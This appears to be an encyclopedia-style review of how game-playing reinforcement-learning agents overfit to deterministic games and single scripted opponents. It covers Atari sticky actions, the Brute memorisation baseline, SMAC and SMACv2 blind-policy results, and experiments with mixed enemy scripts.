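# Overfitting to scripted and randomised behaviour in game-playing reinforcement learning

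## Policies, scripted characters and overfitting in games

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that has brought more reward. Researchers have long tested agents on games because games restart on demand and keep score. But an agent can win by memorising one fixed sequence of moves, or the habits of a single computer-controlled opponent, and it can start losing as soon as the sequence or the opponent changes. This is a form of overfitting, and researchers disagree about what causes it and how to train against it.

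### One game, written out

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) wrote a small version of Pac-Man for their experiments in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, and this section uses it to introduce its terms. The state, s, is a grid that records whether each square holds Pac-Man, a ghost, food, a wall or nothing. The action, a, is a step left, right, up or down, except into a wall. The agent gains 20 points for eating a pellet and 500 for finishing the game, and loses 1 for each step and 200 for dying. An agent that eats ten pellets and finishes in sixty steps therefore ends with 200 − 60 + 500 = 640 points.

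A policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. An episode is one complete game. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which the agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

The word "expected" matters because the same action in the same position can have different results. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. In this version of Pac-Man, the player's moves never fail, and all the uncertainty comes from the ghosts. The simplest ghost, RandomGhost, chooses among its legal moves with equal probability. If it can only move up or right, then Pac-Man's step to the right leads to one of two next states, each with probability 0.5.

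The ghost is a scripted character: a figure whose behaviour follows hand-written rules, random or not, and which does not learn. From the agent's side there is no difference between a ghost and the weather. Write σ(b|s) for the probability that the script chooses action b in state s, and T(s'|s,a,b) for the rules of the game, which turn a pair of moves into a next state. The agent then faces

P(s'|s,a) = Σ_b σ(b|s) T(s'|s,a,b).

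The chance of reaching s' is the sum, over every move the character might make, of the chance that it makes that move times the chance that its move and the agent's together lead to s'. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) uses this sum to turn a game with many players into a single-player problem, and averages the reward over the opponents' moves in the same way.

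Another Pac-Man ghost, the FollowingGhost, moves closer to Pac-Man with probability 0.8. If it replaces the RandomGhost and only one of its two legal moves brings it closer, the same step to the right leads to the same two states, but with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The maze, the scoring and the rules T stay the same, but P changes. Because the agent experiences only P, changing the ghost's script changes the task.

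*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) makes explicit that the substitution requires the other players' policies to be stationary, meaning that they stay the same over time. The agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem whose data depend on those policies. If an opponent learns, the condition fails because σ changes, and P changes with it.

### Overfitting and how to measure it

A policy overfits when it owes part of its success to features of its training conditions that do not carry over to the conditions its makers care about. The usual measure is the generalisation gap. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

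gap(π) = R(π, training conditions) − R(π, test conditions),

where R is the average total reward that policy π collects. "Zero-shot" in their title means that the policy gets no further training before the test. Their standard illustration is Procgen, a suite of games whose levels come from an algorithm: the agent trains on 200 fixed levels, and the test draws from the full range.

The gap between training and test performance is easy to misread. A policy that acts at random will probably have no gap, because it does equally badly everywhere, and a test that is easier than the training can hide a real weakness. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside test performance, never in place of it. The gap is also zero, whatever the policy has learned, if the test conditions are identical to the training conditions. Kirk and colleagues complained in 2021 that much research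 on Atari games still tested policies in exactly the environment they were trained in.

A claim of overfitting always depends on someone's choice of test. A policy might be perfect against the RandomGhost and hopeless against the FollowingGhost. It has solved its task if it was never meant to meet the second ghost, but it has overfitted to a script if its makers wanted a competent Pac-Man player. Nobody can work out from the mathematics which of these the makers wanted, and some of the disagreement in this field is about that.

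### When ignoring the game is optimal

A closed-loop policy chooses its actions according to what it observes, whereas an open-loop policy chooses them by time step alone, for example right on step 1, right on step 2 and up on step 3. If a game always starts in the same state and its transitions are deterministic, some open-loop policy is optimal.

When a game has finitely many states and actions, at least one of its best closed-loop policies never randomises. Because the start is fixed and each action has only one possible result, that policy's first action determines the second state, which determines the second action, and so on to the end of the game. A policy that plays the same list of actions, using only the timestep to choose each one, therefore passes through the same states and collects the same rewards without observing the game. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) states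 the result for teams of agents, where some optimal joint policy ignores everything except the timestep and each agent's own identity.

A clever opponent therefore does not by itself prevent overfitting to a fixed sequence of moves. If a ghost follows a deterministic script that responds to Pac-Man's every turn, it responds the same way whenever Pac-Man repeats the same moves, so the memorised sequence still works. Hiding parts of the map does not help either, because a policy that ignores its observations is unaffected when they contain less information.

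The argument shows that a blind optimal policy exists, but not that training will find one. An agent in a fully predictable game might learn to watch the ghosts, memorise the list of moves, or do some mixture of the two. Both policies earn the same score, so the reward doesn't favour the one that would still work if the game changed.

### What a game can randomise, and when

Four things are open to randomisation, and they do not have the same effect.

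Designers can alter the agent's own actions. The best-known method is sticky actions, in which the game repeats the agent's previous action with a set probability instead of taking the one just chosen. Designers can also vary the starting conditions, as in an older Atari convention that opens each game with a random number of do-nothing moves, up to 30, or the level itself, as Procgen does through procedural generation, which creates levels by algorithm. Finally, they can vary what the other characters do, either with a script that makes random choices, like the RandomGhost's, or by swapping one script for another.

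Randomness in games also differs in when the game draws it. The game draws per-step noise, such as sticky actions, afresh at every step. Per-episode variation, such as a start position or the layout of a maze, is drawn once and held fixed until the episode ends. Kirk and colleagues call a feature of this second kind the context, and their definition requires that it never change within an episode.

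Varying each episode stops an agent from relying on a single memorised list of actions, but if there are few variations, the agent may still memorise a list for each. *First return, then explore* (2020), which introduced the published form of the Atari-playing algorithm Go-Explore, makes this point about the do-nothing moves at the start of a game. They produce only 30 possible starting states, so memorisation is harder but still possible. The game is deterministic after the start, so an agent that can tell the starting states apart can choose the right list from the opening screen and then ignore the screen for the rest of the game.

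Computers generate per-step noise from a seed, a starting number that fixes the whole sequence of random draws. Kirk and colleagues note that any random game could in theory be treated as a deterministic one whose context is the seed, though they assume a fresh random seed every time. If a laboratory trains and tests on one seed that restarts with each game, the random draws are the same in every episode and the open-loop argument applies again in full.

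Whether memory helps an agent predict a scripted character depends on when the character's random choices are made. For example, a coin toss at the start of the game might select either a ghost that always turns left at junctions or one that always turns right. The agent faces even odds at the first junction, but if it remembers that turn, it can predict all the later ones. If a ghost instead tosses a coin at every junction, its first turn is just as uncertain, and remembering it doesn't help predict the rest. Setting σ(left|s) = 1/2 correctly describes this ghost at every junction, but it describes the ghost selected at the start correctly only at the first junction.

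When an opponent's script is drawn at random, the agent cannot see which script it has met. Bighashdel and colleagues recover the formula in this case by letting s stand for the whole history of play, so that σ(b|s) can become more precise as evidence accumulates. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each opponent strategy its own transition function. The strategy holds for one episode, and the team of agents cannot influence which one it faces. The opponent still reacts to what the team does within the episode, so "fixed" here refers to the opponent's rule, and its behaviour can differ a great deal from game to game.

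### A guard at a crossing

A toy example shows which kinds of randomness make it useful for an agent to look before it acts. A guard walks a loop of four squares, one of which the agent must cross, so the guard blocks the crossing one step in every four. The agent can wait as long as it likes but has only one attempt, and it loses if it steps out while the guard is there.

Suppose first that the guard begins every game on the same square and blocks the crossing on steps 4, 8, 12 and so on. The blind policy "cross on step 1" and a policy that watches the guard both always succeed, so watching the guard earns no extra reward.

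Suppose the game now draws the guard's starting square at random once per episode. For any given step, exactly one of the four starting squares puts the guard on the crossing, so the blind policy succeeds in 3/4 of games no matter when it crosses. A watching policy succeeds every time because it can see where the guard is on the round and work out whether the next step is safe.

In another version of the game, the guard doesn't walk a round. It appears on the crossing with probability 1/4, independently at each attempt, and only after the agent has committed to crossing. The blind policy again succeeds 3/4 of the time, and so does the watching policy. For a blind agent, this game is no more predictable than the previous one, but the agent has no reason to watch, because nothing it sees beforehand helps predict whether the guard will appear.

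Watching can help with per-step noise as well as per-episode variation. If the guard still appears at random on each step, but the agent can see it before moving and it stays still while the agent decides, the watching policy can wait for a clear step and is safe again.

| How the guard behaves | Blind policy succeeds | Watching policy succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Same round, same starting square in every game | always | always |
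| Same round, starting square drawn once per game | 3/4 of games | always |
| Appears with probability 1/4 at each step, visible before the agent moves | 3/4 of games | always, given time to wait |
| Appears with probability 1/4 after the agent commits | 3/4 of games | 3/4 of games |

Variation rewards an agent for observing its environment only if the agent can detect the variation in time to respond. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026), a paper on planning, describes a similar case. An obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage of a short route, while a longer route is safe. The short route may be better, but only if the agent can choose a passage after learning which one is open. A planner that must fix its moves in advance has to evaluate "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" as separate gambles, and may reasonably reject both.

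The guard example also shows how the generalisation gap can mislead. Suppose a policy trained on the fixed round learns to cross blindly on step 1. When tested with random starting squares, its score falls from 1 to 3/4, and this gap of 1/4 reveals the overfitting. A second policy, trained against the guard who appears after the agent commits, has no reason to learn to watch, so suppose it also crosses blindly. It scores 3/4 both in training and on the same test, so its gap is zero, even though a watching policy would have won the one game in four that it loses on the test.

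### Four views of the cause and the remedy

Researchers accept these findings but disagree about which of them explains the failures of trained systems. Ellis and colleagues blame predictable games, having found that policies with access to little more than the clock could win many StarCraft battles. On this view, the remedy is to vary the game until such policies stop winning. Another explanation is training against a single scripted opponent. Kim and colleagues saw near-perfect win rates against such an opponent collapse when its strategy changed, and the proposed remedy is to train against many opponents. Others hold that a policy can win even a well-randomised game by relying on a cue that predicts the right action in training but doesn't determine it, such as the position of the enemy's paddle in Pong rather than that of the ball. They argue that this can be exposed only by tests in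 which the cue no longer predicts the right action. Bono and colleagues found policies that did better in noisy games when trained without the noise, which suggests that randomness should be included in tests but sometimes left out of training.

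## The case that predictable games are to blame

A fixed list of moves can earn a perfect score in a game that replays identically, so a high score there doesn't show that an agent can play the game in the sense most people would mean. Researchers who blame predictable games conclude that a test must contain some surprises for its scores to show whether an agent is skilled or is replaying a recording. They also conclude that training without surprises gives an agent no incentive to learn to handle them. The claim about testing follows almost directly from the open-loop argument, but the one about training depends on what agents learn, which only experiments can establish.

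### How Atari games lost their randomness

Much of the early evidence comes from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a research platform that runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that the platform was fully deterministic, down to the starting state of each game.

People who played these games on the console saw more variety than that. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that the games commonly generated a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers from a seed stored in the cartridge. The games moved one step along this sequence every frame, even on the title screen. Because a person never takes exactly the same time to start playing, each playthrough began at a different point in the sequence. When a program presses start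 on the same frame every time, enemies whose movements looked random to a person repeat them exactly.

### The Brute

To test how well an agent could play by memorisation alone, Machado and colleagues used the Brute, a search algorithm that some of them had designed to exploit this determinism. The Brute keeps a tree of every game it has played. Each node is the full history of actions taken and screens seen since the game began, and each branch is an action. The same action after the same history always has the same result, so the Brute needs to try it only once.

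After each game, the Brute works backwards from the final move and updates the value of every action it took:

q(h,a) = r + max_b q(h′,b).

Here r is the reward for taking action a after history h, and h′ is the longer history that results. The value q is the highest total reward the Brute has found from that point on. Untried actions count as minus infinity, which makes q a lower bound, since an untried branch might be better.

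In the next game, the Brute replays its best sequence so far but occasionally makes a random move. Suppose its best game scored 400 points. It repeats the first 299 moves, then makes a random one. It has no records from that point, so it continues at random and finishes with 450. From then on, it replays this new sequence instead. The chance of a random move at a node is 0.05/log(n + 1), where n is the number of visits to that node, so the Brute experiments less and less with openings it has played many times.

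Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning algorithms on five games. DQN trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen. Their version of Sarsa learns values from hand-designed visual features. Each algorithm played for 50 million frames, and its score was its average over the last 100 games it played while learning. The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. They also cite an earlier comparison, which used a different protocol, where the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

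The Brute did badly on the other three games, and on Freeway it scored 1.1 where both learning algorithms scored about 32. The Brute has to find a good sequence by chance before it can replay one.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as the standard remedy, with a probability of 0.25 on each frame that the previously executed action replaces the new one. If the two actions are the same, nothing changes. A memorised sequence is therefore vulnerable only when it switches from one action to another, and each switch happens on time with probability 0.75. A sequence with ten switches runs exactly as planned with probability

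0.75^10 ≈ 0.056,

or about 6%. With fifty switches, the probability is less than one in a million.

An agent that watches the screen is at much less risk, because the delays are short. The chance that the old action continues for exactly k extra frames is 0.25^k × 0.75, which gives an average delay of a third of a frame. (Machado and colleagues print the general formula with the two probabilities swapped, but this version follows from their definition.) In their experiments the agents chose an action once every five frames, so a new choice had only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of never taking effect.

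*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) likens sticky actions to a person's inability to press a button on exactly the intended frame. *First return, then explore* argues that scores competitive with a human's should still be achievable under sticky actions, because the games were designed for people.

Machado and colleagues then repeated their comparison with sticky actions switched on.

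| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, deterministic | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

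The Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders. DQN lost 11% on Asterix and changed by 3% or less on the other four games. Sarsa lost nearly a fifth of its score on both Asterix and Space Invaders, so the noise hurt learning algorithms too, but no other algorithm's losses came close to the Brute's.

The Brute collapsed because it stores what it learns separately for each exact history. Those histories include the screens, and this implementation also estimated the probability of each result, so the Brute could in principle handle chance. But one late move produces a slightly different screen, and therefore a history the Brute may never have seen, even if the position is almost identical to one it has seen many times. The probability of encountering the same long history again shrinks exponentially with its length. DQN and Sarsa, by contrast, can apply what they learned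 in one position to similar ones.

These results strongly support the claim about testing. Without sticky actions, an algorithm with no ability to generalise between similar positions could rank first on Asterix, but with them it came last. The results are much weaker evidence about training, because the agents in the sticky columns also learned with sticky actions. DQN's score of 3,123 on Asterix shows that it can learn to play an unpredictable version of the game, but not how well the DQN that scored 3,501 in the deterministic version would have played with the same noise. That agent might have memorised a great deal.

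### Disturbing agents that have already learned

Hausknecht and Stone's earlier experiment comes closer to testing the claim about training, because they took two trained agents and ran both on 61 Atari games with several kinds of added randomness. The agents were neural networks produced by an evolutionary method, which keeps and varies the networks that score well. One, memorizing-NEAT, had evolved on fully deterministic games. The other, randomized-NEAT, had evolved on the same games with a random action substituted on one frame in 200.

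Randomized-NEAT scored lower than memorizing-NEAT in the undisturbed games but tolerated noise better. Replacing the agent's action with a random one on one frame in 200 drastically reduced memorizing-NEAT's performance, although this is only about 18 random actions a minute at 60 frames a second. Repeating the agent's last action at random moments, which is similar to sticky actions, reduced memorizing-NEAT's performance at least as much but had very little effect on randomized-NEAT.

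One agent was trained with noise and the other without it, and the one trained without it proved fragile, as the view predicts. But both agents were produced by evolution, not reinforcement learning, and each result came from a single evaluation of the 61 games. Hausknecht and Stone also judged each kind of randomness by whether it hurt the memorising agent and spared randomized-NEAT. That is a sensible way to choose a test if randomized-NEAT is the better player, but it favours methods that mimic the noise in randomized-NEAT's own training.

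Hausknecht and Stone's results for random starts illustrate the problem. They began each game with between 0 and 499 do-nothing moves, far more than the usual maximum of 30. Memorizing-NEAT's score changed on every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way, but randomized-NEAT's performance also fell badly. They suggested that the method might be too harsh. Alternatively, randomized-NEAT may have learned to cope with random actions but not with unfamiliar starting positions, in which case the test exposed a real weakness.

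### Other ways to make Atari less predictable

Short idle starts are gentler. *Go-Explore* (2019) explains that they work because a timer controls the positions of hazards and enemies in most Atari games. The effect varies between games, and Machado and colleagues report no effect in Freeway. They also note that methods like the Brute still do well with idle starts.

Another option is to start the agent from positions sampled from a person's game. These positions can vary far more than those reached after a few idle frames, but Machado and colleagues object that scores from different positions aren't comparable. An agent that starts late in a game of Pong, for example, can't score the full 21 points. Researchers also have to choose the positions, so their preferences can influence the test. As with idle starts, the rest of the game is deterministic and the Brute can still exploit it.

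Random actions keep the whole game unpredictable, but they can make an agent fail even when it plays well. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, a single wrong move can send the character over the edge. A random delay before each action takes effect causes a similar problem, because the agent can't cancel a move that has become dangerous. With sticky actions, the agent can send a do-nothing command before it reaches the edge, and the old move will probably stop in time. OpenAI's Gym, another research platform, instead made each action last a random number of frames. Machado and colleagues note that an agent can't react to anything that happens during such an action.

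### What the change did to published results

Researchers did not all adopt the same rules. The published scores for the best-known Atari algorithms of the period, including DQN and its successors C51, Rainbow and IQN, came from tests without sticky actions. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) released *Dopamine*, a software package with sticky actions on by default, and ran all four algorithms under both the published settings and their own. On Space Invaders, the algorithms' relative performance looked much the same under both. On Seaquest, C51 led by a wide margin under the published settings, but IQN appeared to lead from early in training under Dopamine's.

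The new settings differed in other ways too, such as no longer ending a training episode when the player lost one of several lives. Castro and colleagues attribute the difference in the scale of the scores mostly to sticky actions, but their comparison can't isolate what changed the order on Seaquest.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) re-evaluated Rainbow on a scale where 0% is a random player and 100% is the human world record. Rainbow's median score was 4.20% as originally published and 2.61% under the rules that Machado and colleagues recommend. That drop of 1.59 points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and the much older DQN when both trained under the same procedures. The rules of the test therefore matter about as much as several years of work on algorithms. Like the previous result, though, the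 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predictability, because the recommended rules also withheld information about lost lives and made the agent choose among all 18 joystick actions, including ones that do nothing in a given game.

Most implementations still use idle starts by default, beginning games with up to 30 do-nothing moves, according to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025).

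### StarCraft battles won by the clock

The Brute is an artificial case, since nobody proposed it as a good way to play games. Ellis and colleagues used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, to test whether standard learning algorithms could also win without seeing the game. Each agent controls one unit, and the enemy army follows the game's built-in script. Each battle starts with the same units in the same places every time.

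Ellis and colleagues trained blind and ordinary versions of the algorithms MAPPO, which adjusts a policy directly, and QMIX, which learns to estimate the value of the team's actions. The blind policies received only the timestep and a number identifying the agent, although training could still use the full state of the game to evaluate their actions. The researchers trained a blind QMIX only for battles that blind MAPPO hadn't completely solved.

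| Result | Battles |
|---|---|
| Blind MAPPO did as well as ordinary MAPPO | bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z |
| Blind policies won often, but clearly less than ordinary ones | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| Blind QMIX did well where blind MAPPO had fallen short | 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 |
| Neither blind version learned a good policy | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

The names mostly list the units, so in 3s5z each side has three stalkers and five zealots. The enemy has more units in all four battles where the blind policies failed, and in corridor, six zealots must hold a narrow passage against twenty-four attackers. Being outnumbered can't be the whole explanation, because blind policies often won at 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m.

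The failures don't prove that those four battles need a policy that reacts, because training may have missed a good fixed plan. This clearly happened with MAPPO in 2c_vs_64zg, where blind MAPPO learned nothing but blind QMIX did well. The successes are easier to interpret, because if a policy can win with so little information, the battle doesn't require more.

But an appendix to the SMACv2 paper says that the blind policies also had access to the available-actions mask, which rules out actions that the unit can't currently take, such as attacking an enemy beyond its range. A policy with the mask can react to the battle by following a rule like "attack enemy 1 if possible, otherwise enemy 2, otherwise advance". Ellis and colleagues removed the mask in a different experiment, about hidden enemies, because it was hiding the effect they wanted to measure. The blind victories in SMAC therefore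 show that a clock and a list of legal moves are often enough to win, which is still a damaging result for a benchmark of this kind, but they don't show that a fixed sequence of actions would have won.

### Predicting values without seeing the battle

Ellis and colleagues also checked how much ordinary policies depended on what they saw. For each battle, they took three trained QMIX policies and recorded 8,192 games from each policy for training and 4,096 for evaluation. QMIX learns Q-values, which estimate the total future reward the team can expect from its actions. They then trained a new network to predict the original Q-values from inputs that lacked some or all of the information about the units.

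With everything about the units hidden, the new network's typical error was between 5% and 10% of the average Q-value for most of a battle, and it peaked at about 15%. Even a network that saw everything made some errors, so the extra error caused by hiding the information is a more useful measure. This was at most 7% of the average Q-value in any SMAC battle, and it reached 7% in 5m_vs_6m, one of the four battles that the blind policies couldn't learn.

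Low error means that these battles unfold in much the same way each time, so elapsed time is a good predictor of how well the team is doing. It may not be enough to choose the team's next action. If two actions' Q-values differ by only 2%, a prediction with a 5% error could easily rank them in the wrong order. The recorded games also came from skilled policies playing under familiar conditions. If little went wrong in those games, they would give few signs of whether a policy uses its observations well when something does.

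### Random teams and random starting positions

SMACv2, the redesigned benchmark, changes the units and their positions before every battle. Each of StarCraft's three races supplies three unit types. Two have a 45% chance each of being selected, and the third, usually one with an especially strong or awkward ability, has a 10% chance. When the armies are the same size, both sides get the same mix. Even a team of five can have 21 different compositions.

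Starting positions vary as well. In some battles the agents' units appear at random places on one side of the map, with the enemy in mirror-image positions. In others the agents' units start in the middle, with enemies along the four diagonals. An agent could conceivably memorise a list of actions for each of 30 idle starts, but not for this many starting positions. SMAC gave every unit the same sight and attack ranges, while SMACv2 restores the units' real ranges, with a minimum attack range of 2.

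The blind policy, based on MAPPO and trained for 10 million steps, didn't learn to play well on any SMACv2 map. Ordinary MAPPO and QMIX both reached high win rates on some of those maps, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the failure there. The results of the Q-value experiment were consistent with this. In the five-unit battles, hiding all the information about the units added between 12% and 18% to the error, compared with a maximum of 7% in SMAC.

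The ordinary algorithms also did worse in the new battles, and they rarely won when outnumbered, especially with 20 units against 23. Ellis and colleagues removed one change at a time from the five-unit battles and traced much of the difficulty to the starting positions. With fixed starting positions, ordinary MAPPO won close to 100% of the time. Varying the unit types also made a large difference, but the new ranges made only a small one. The policies in this experiment could see the battle, so it measured what makes the battles hard, which may differ from what makes sight necessary.

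Hidden information starts to matter once the game is randomised. Ellis and colleagues built a further version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it, so the others must infer its position from that agent's behaviour. They removed the available-actions mask for this experiment. Teams of six agents fighting five enemies came close to solving some of the battles when every agent could see all enemies in range, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first to spot an enemy could see it.

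### What these changes leave alone

Neither sticky actions nor random starts change the rules that the other characters follow. With sticky actions, the probability of the next state becomes

0.75 × P(s′|s,a) + 0.25 × P(s′|s,a_prev),

where a_prev is the previously executed action. The scripted character's rule, σ, sits inside both terms and is the same as before. Random starts leave P itself untouched.

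Both methods can still show an agent more of a script. If a ghost reacts to Pac-Man's position, an agent that keeps getting pushed off its usual path will see the ghost's reactions in more positions. But a weakness in the ghost's rule will be present in all of those positions, so an agent that learns to exploit it will do well however much its own moves or starting point vary.

Hausknecht and Stone suggested that two-player games might be the best way to get around Atari's determinism, with the other player supplying the randomness. Machado and colleagues' new version of the platform let researchers select the alternative modes and difficulty levels built into many Atari cartridges, which could change how a game behaves. They offered these mainly for studying whether skills transfer between similar games, and kept sticky actions as the remedy for memorisation.

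SMACv2 kept the built-in enemy script and used the same probabilities for each unit type in training and testing. Ellis and colleagues watched the battles and saw that the enemy tended to chase the agents' units aggressively, which let the agents lure it out of position. This tactic works with many teams and starting positions, so a policy that relies on it can do well throughout SMACv2 without facing an enemy that doesn't chase.

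## The case that a single scripted opponent is to blame

Some researchers think the main problem is an enemy script that never changes, like the one SMACv2 kept. Training reinforces whatever beats that script, and the reward doesn't measure how the policy would do against a different one.

### The best response to one script

R(π,σ) is the average reward of policy π against script σ over all the starting positions in training. The policy that maximises R(π,σ) is called a best response to σ. Random starts add situations to the average, but the opponent is σ in all of them.

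Suppose enemy soldiers follow one of two scripts. Under the first, they shoot at the nearest target, so a wounded unit should drop back. Under the second, they shoot at the weakest target, so a wounded unit should step forward to draw fire while its teammates attack. These tactics come from *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a modified version of the StarCraft battles, but the win rates below are invented.

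| Tactic | Enemy shoots the nearest | Enemy shoots the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Wounded units drop back | 100% | 20% |
| Wounded units step forward | 20% | 100% |
| Wait to see whom the enemy shoots, then choose | 90% | 90% |

A policy that trains only against the first script should learn to drop back, and it will then lose four in five games against the second. If the two scripts are equally likely, waiting is the best tactic, because it wins 90% of games and the others win 60%. But against the first script, waiting wins ten percentage points fewer games than dropping back, so training on that script alone steers the policy away from the tactic that would have protected it against the second.

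In some games, no policy does well against every opponent. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship that must cross a small grid without meeting a pirate. Neither can see the other. Some pirate strategy blocks any route the ship commits to, but if the ship knew the pirate's plan, it could go the other way. A loss to a second opponent is therefore evidence of overfitting only if a better policy was available.

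### A game with a known perfect defence

Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) removed that doubt in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* by choosing a game with a known perfect strategy. The board has levels 0 to K, and an attacker tries to get at least one piece to level K. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level. The defender wins by destroying all the pieces.

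A piece at level i must survive K − i more turns to reach the top. Against a defender who chose at random, it would do so with probability 2^−(K−i). The sum of these probabilities is the potential of the position:

φ(S) = Σ_i n_i 2^−(K−i),

where n_i is the number of pieces at level i. The perfect defence is to destroy whichever set has the higher potential. The surviving set then has at most half of the total, and its potential doubles when its pieces move up, so the total never rises. A piece on the top level has a potential of 1 by itself. A defender who starts below 1 and plays this way therefore can't lose, while an attacker who starts at 1 or above can always win.

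For example, take a board with K = 3, one piece at level 2 and three pieces at level 0. The level-2 piece has a potential of 1/2, and the other three have a combined potential of 3/8. If the attacker separates the level-2 piece from the rest, the defender should destroy it. A defender that chooses the set with more pieces destroys the other three and loses immediately.

Raghu and colleagues trained neural networks to defend boards with 5 to 25 levels. The starting positions varied, but all had a potential of 0.95, so a perfect defender would always win. The attacker in training also played perfectly, dividing the pieces as evenly as possible. In the test, the networks faced a weaker attacker that made lopsided divisions, with only 10% to 40% of the potential in the smaller set. This attacker should be easier to beat, because a good defender can destroy most of the potential in one turn. The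 networks played well against the perfect attacker but significantly worse against the weaker one.

If the attacker splits a potential of 0.95 evenly, each set has 0.475, and whichever one the defender destroys, the other doubles back to 0.95. If the split is 40% to 60% and the defender destroys the smaller set, the remaining 0.57 doubles to 1.14, enough for a perfect attacker to force a win. With a 10% to 90% split, the same mistake leaves 1.71. The perfect attacker offered choices that hardly mattered, so the networks probably had little opportunity to learn which set to destroy when the choice was important. Raghu and colleagues also gave the networks a choice between an empty set and a set with one piece in it. The networks sometimes destroyed the empty set, and did so more often on boards with more levels.

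This failure differs from the one in the payoff table, where beating the first script meant giving up wins against the second. In this experiment, one simple rule is perfect against both attackers and would have earned the maximum score in training. The experiment also shows that a stronger training opponent isn't necessarily a better one, since no attacker could be stronger than the one these networks trained against. But the result is old and comes from small networks in an abstract game, so it can't show how common this failure is elsewhere.

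### What SMAC's enemy does

The opponent's script in SMAC, the original set of StarCraft battles, isn't obvious. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that StarCraft's built-in AI controls the enemy army using handcrafted rules, and that the enemy's behaviour "differs across individual runs".

Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) doubted this while building SMAClite, a lightweight copy of the benchmark, because the enemy units seemed to behave very simply. In three SMAC battles (MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor), they had the agents act at random and varied the built-in AI's difficulty setting while keeping the random seed constant. The enemy behaved identically at every level, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. Nothing changed even when they removed the AI from the game,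 so that no player controlled the enemy units.

Michalski and colleagues concluded that the enemy receives a single order, which the designers wrote into each map file. This attack-move order sends the enemy units to a given point, usually where the agents' units start. They attack anyone on the way and guard the point after reaching it. Deng and colleagues also found this kind of order in the map files. The enemy units choose their own targets as they march, generally the nearest agents, but a "hate value" can redirect them, for example towards a unit that is attacking them.

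The fixed seed resolves most of the apparent conflict with Rashid and colleagues, who say that the time a unit must wait between shots is partly random. With a constant seed, these delays should be the same in every game. With a new seed, one unit might fire slightly earlier, a different unit might die first, and the enemy might then choose a different target. The randomness that Rashid and colleagues describe can therefore change the enemy's actions between runs without changing its rule, σ. Michalski and colleagues didn't show that SMAC's battles repeat exactly under ordinary conditions.

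The two accounts do disagree about what controls the enemy units, and the test that removed the AI is strong evidence on this point. The test covered only three maps and battles in which agents acted at random, so the AI could in principle take control in other circumstances. But Deng and colleagues saw enemy units in the battle 3s5z_vs_3s6z reach the agents' starting point, find nobody to attack and stay there. Many learned policies won by keeping the agents hidden until this happened and then killing the enemy units one at a time. An AI with even a basic strategy would have sent the units to look for the agents.

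### Two scripts are harder than one

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of the enemy's script in 10m_vs_11m, where ten marines fight eleven. They replaced the usual enemy with one that shot at the nearest marine, one that shot at the weakest, or one that chose between these strategies at random. Against either strategy alone, both QMIX and MAPPO learned to win all or nearly all games within 2 million steps. Against the random mixture, QMIX won 36.88% of games and MAPPO won 39.38%.

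Deng and colleagues' explanation, that the agents need time to work out which strategy they are facing, can't be complete. A policy that could beat only one of the strategies would win about half of its games. Both algorithms did worse than that, even though each had easily learned such a policy when the script was fixed. Mixing the strategies therefore interfered with learning, as well as making the game harder to win.

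*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) demonstrates a weakness that may contribute to the problem. In its toy game, two agents each choose A, B or C, and they do best if both choose A. After the agents had trained, the researchers changed the payoffs so that C became the best joint choice. WQMIX, a more flexible relative of QMIX, didn't adapt, but an algorithm that had also kept track of the second- and third-best choices switched quickly. A random mixture of scripts may also require a learner to remember tactics that recently looked second-best, although it differs from a single change of payoffs.

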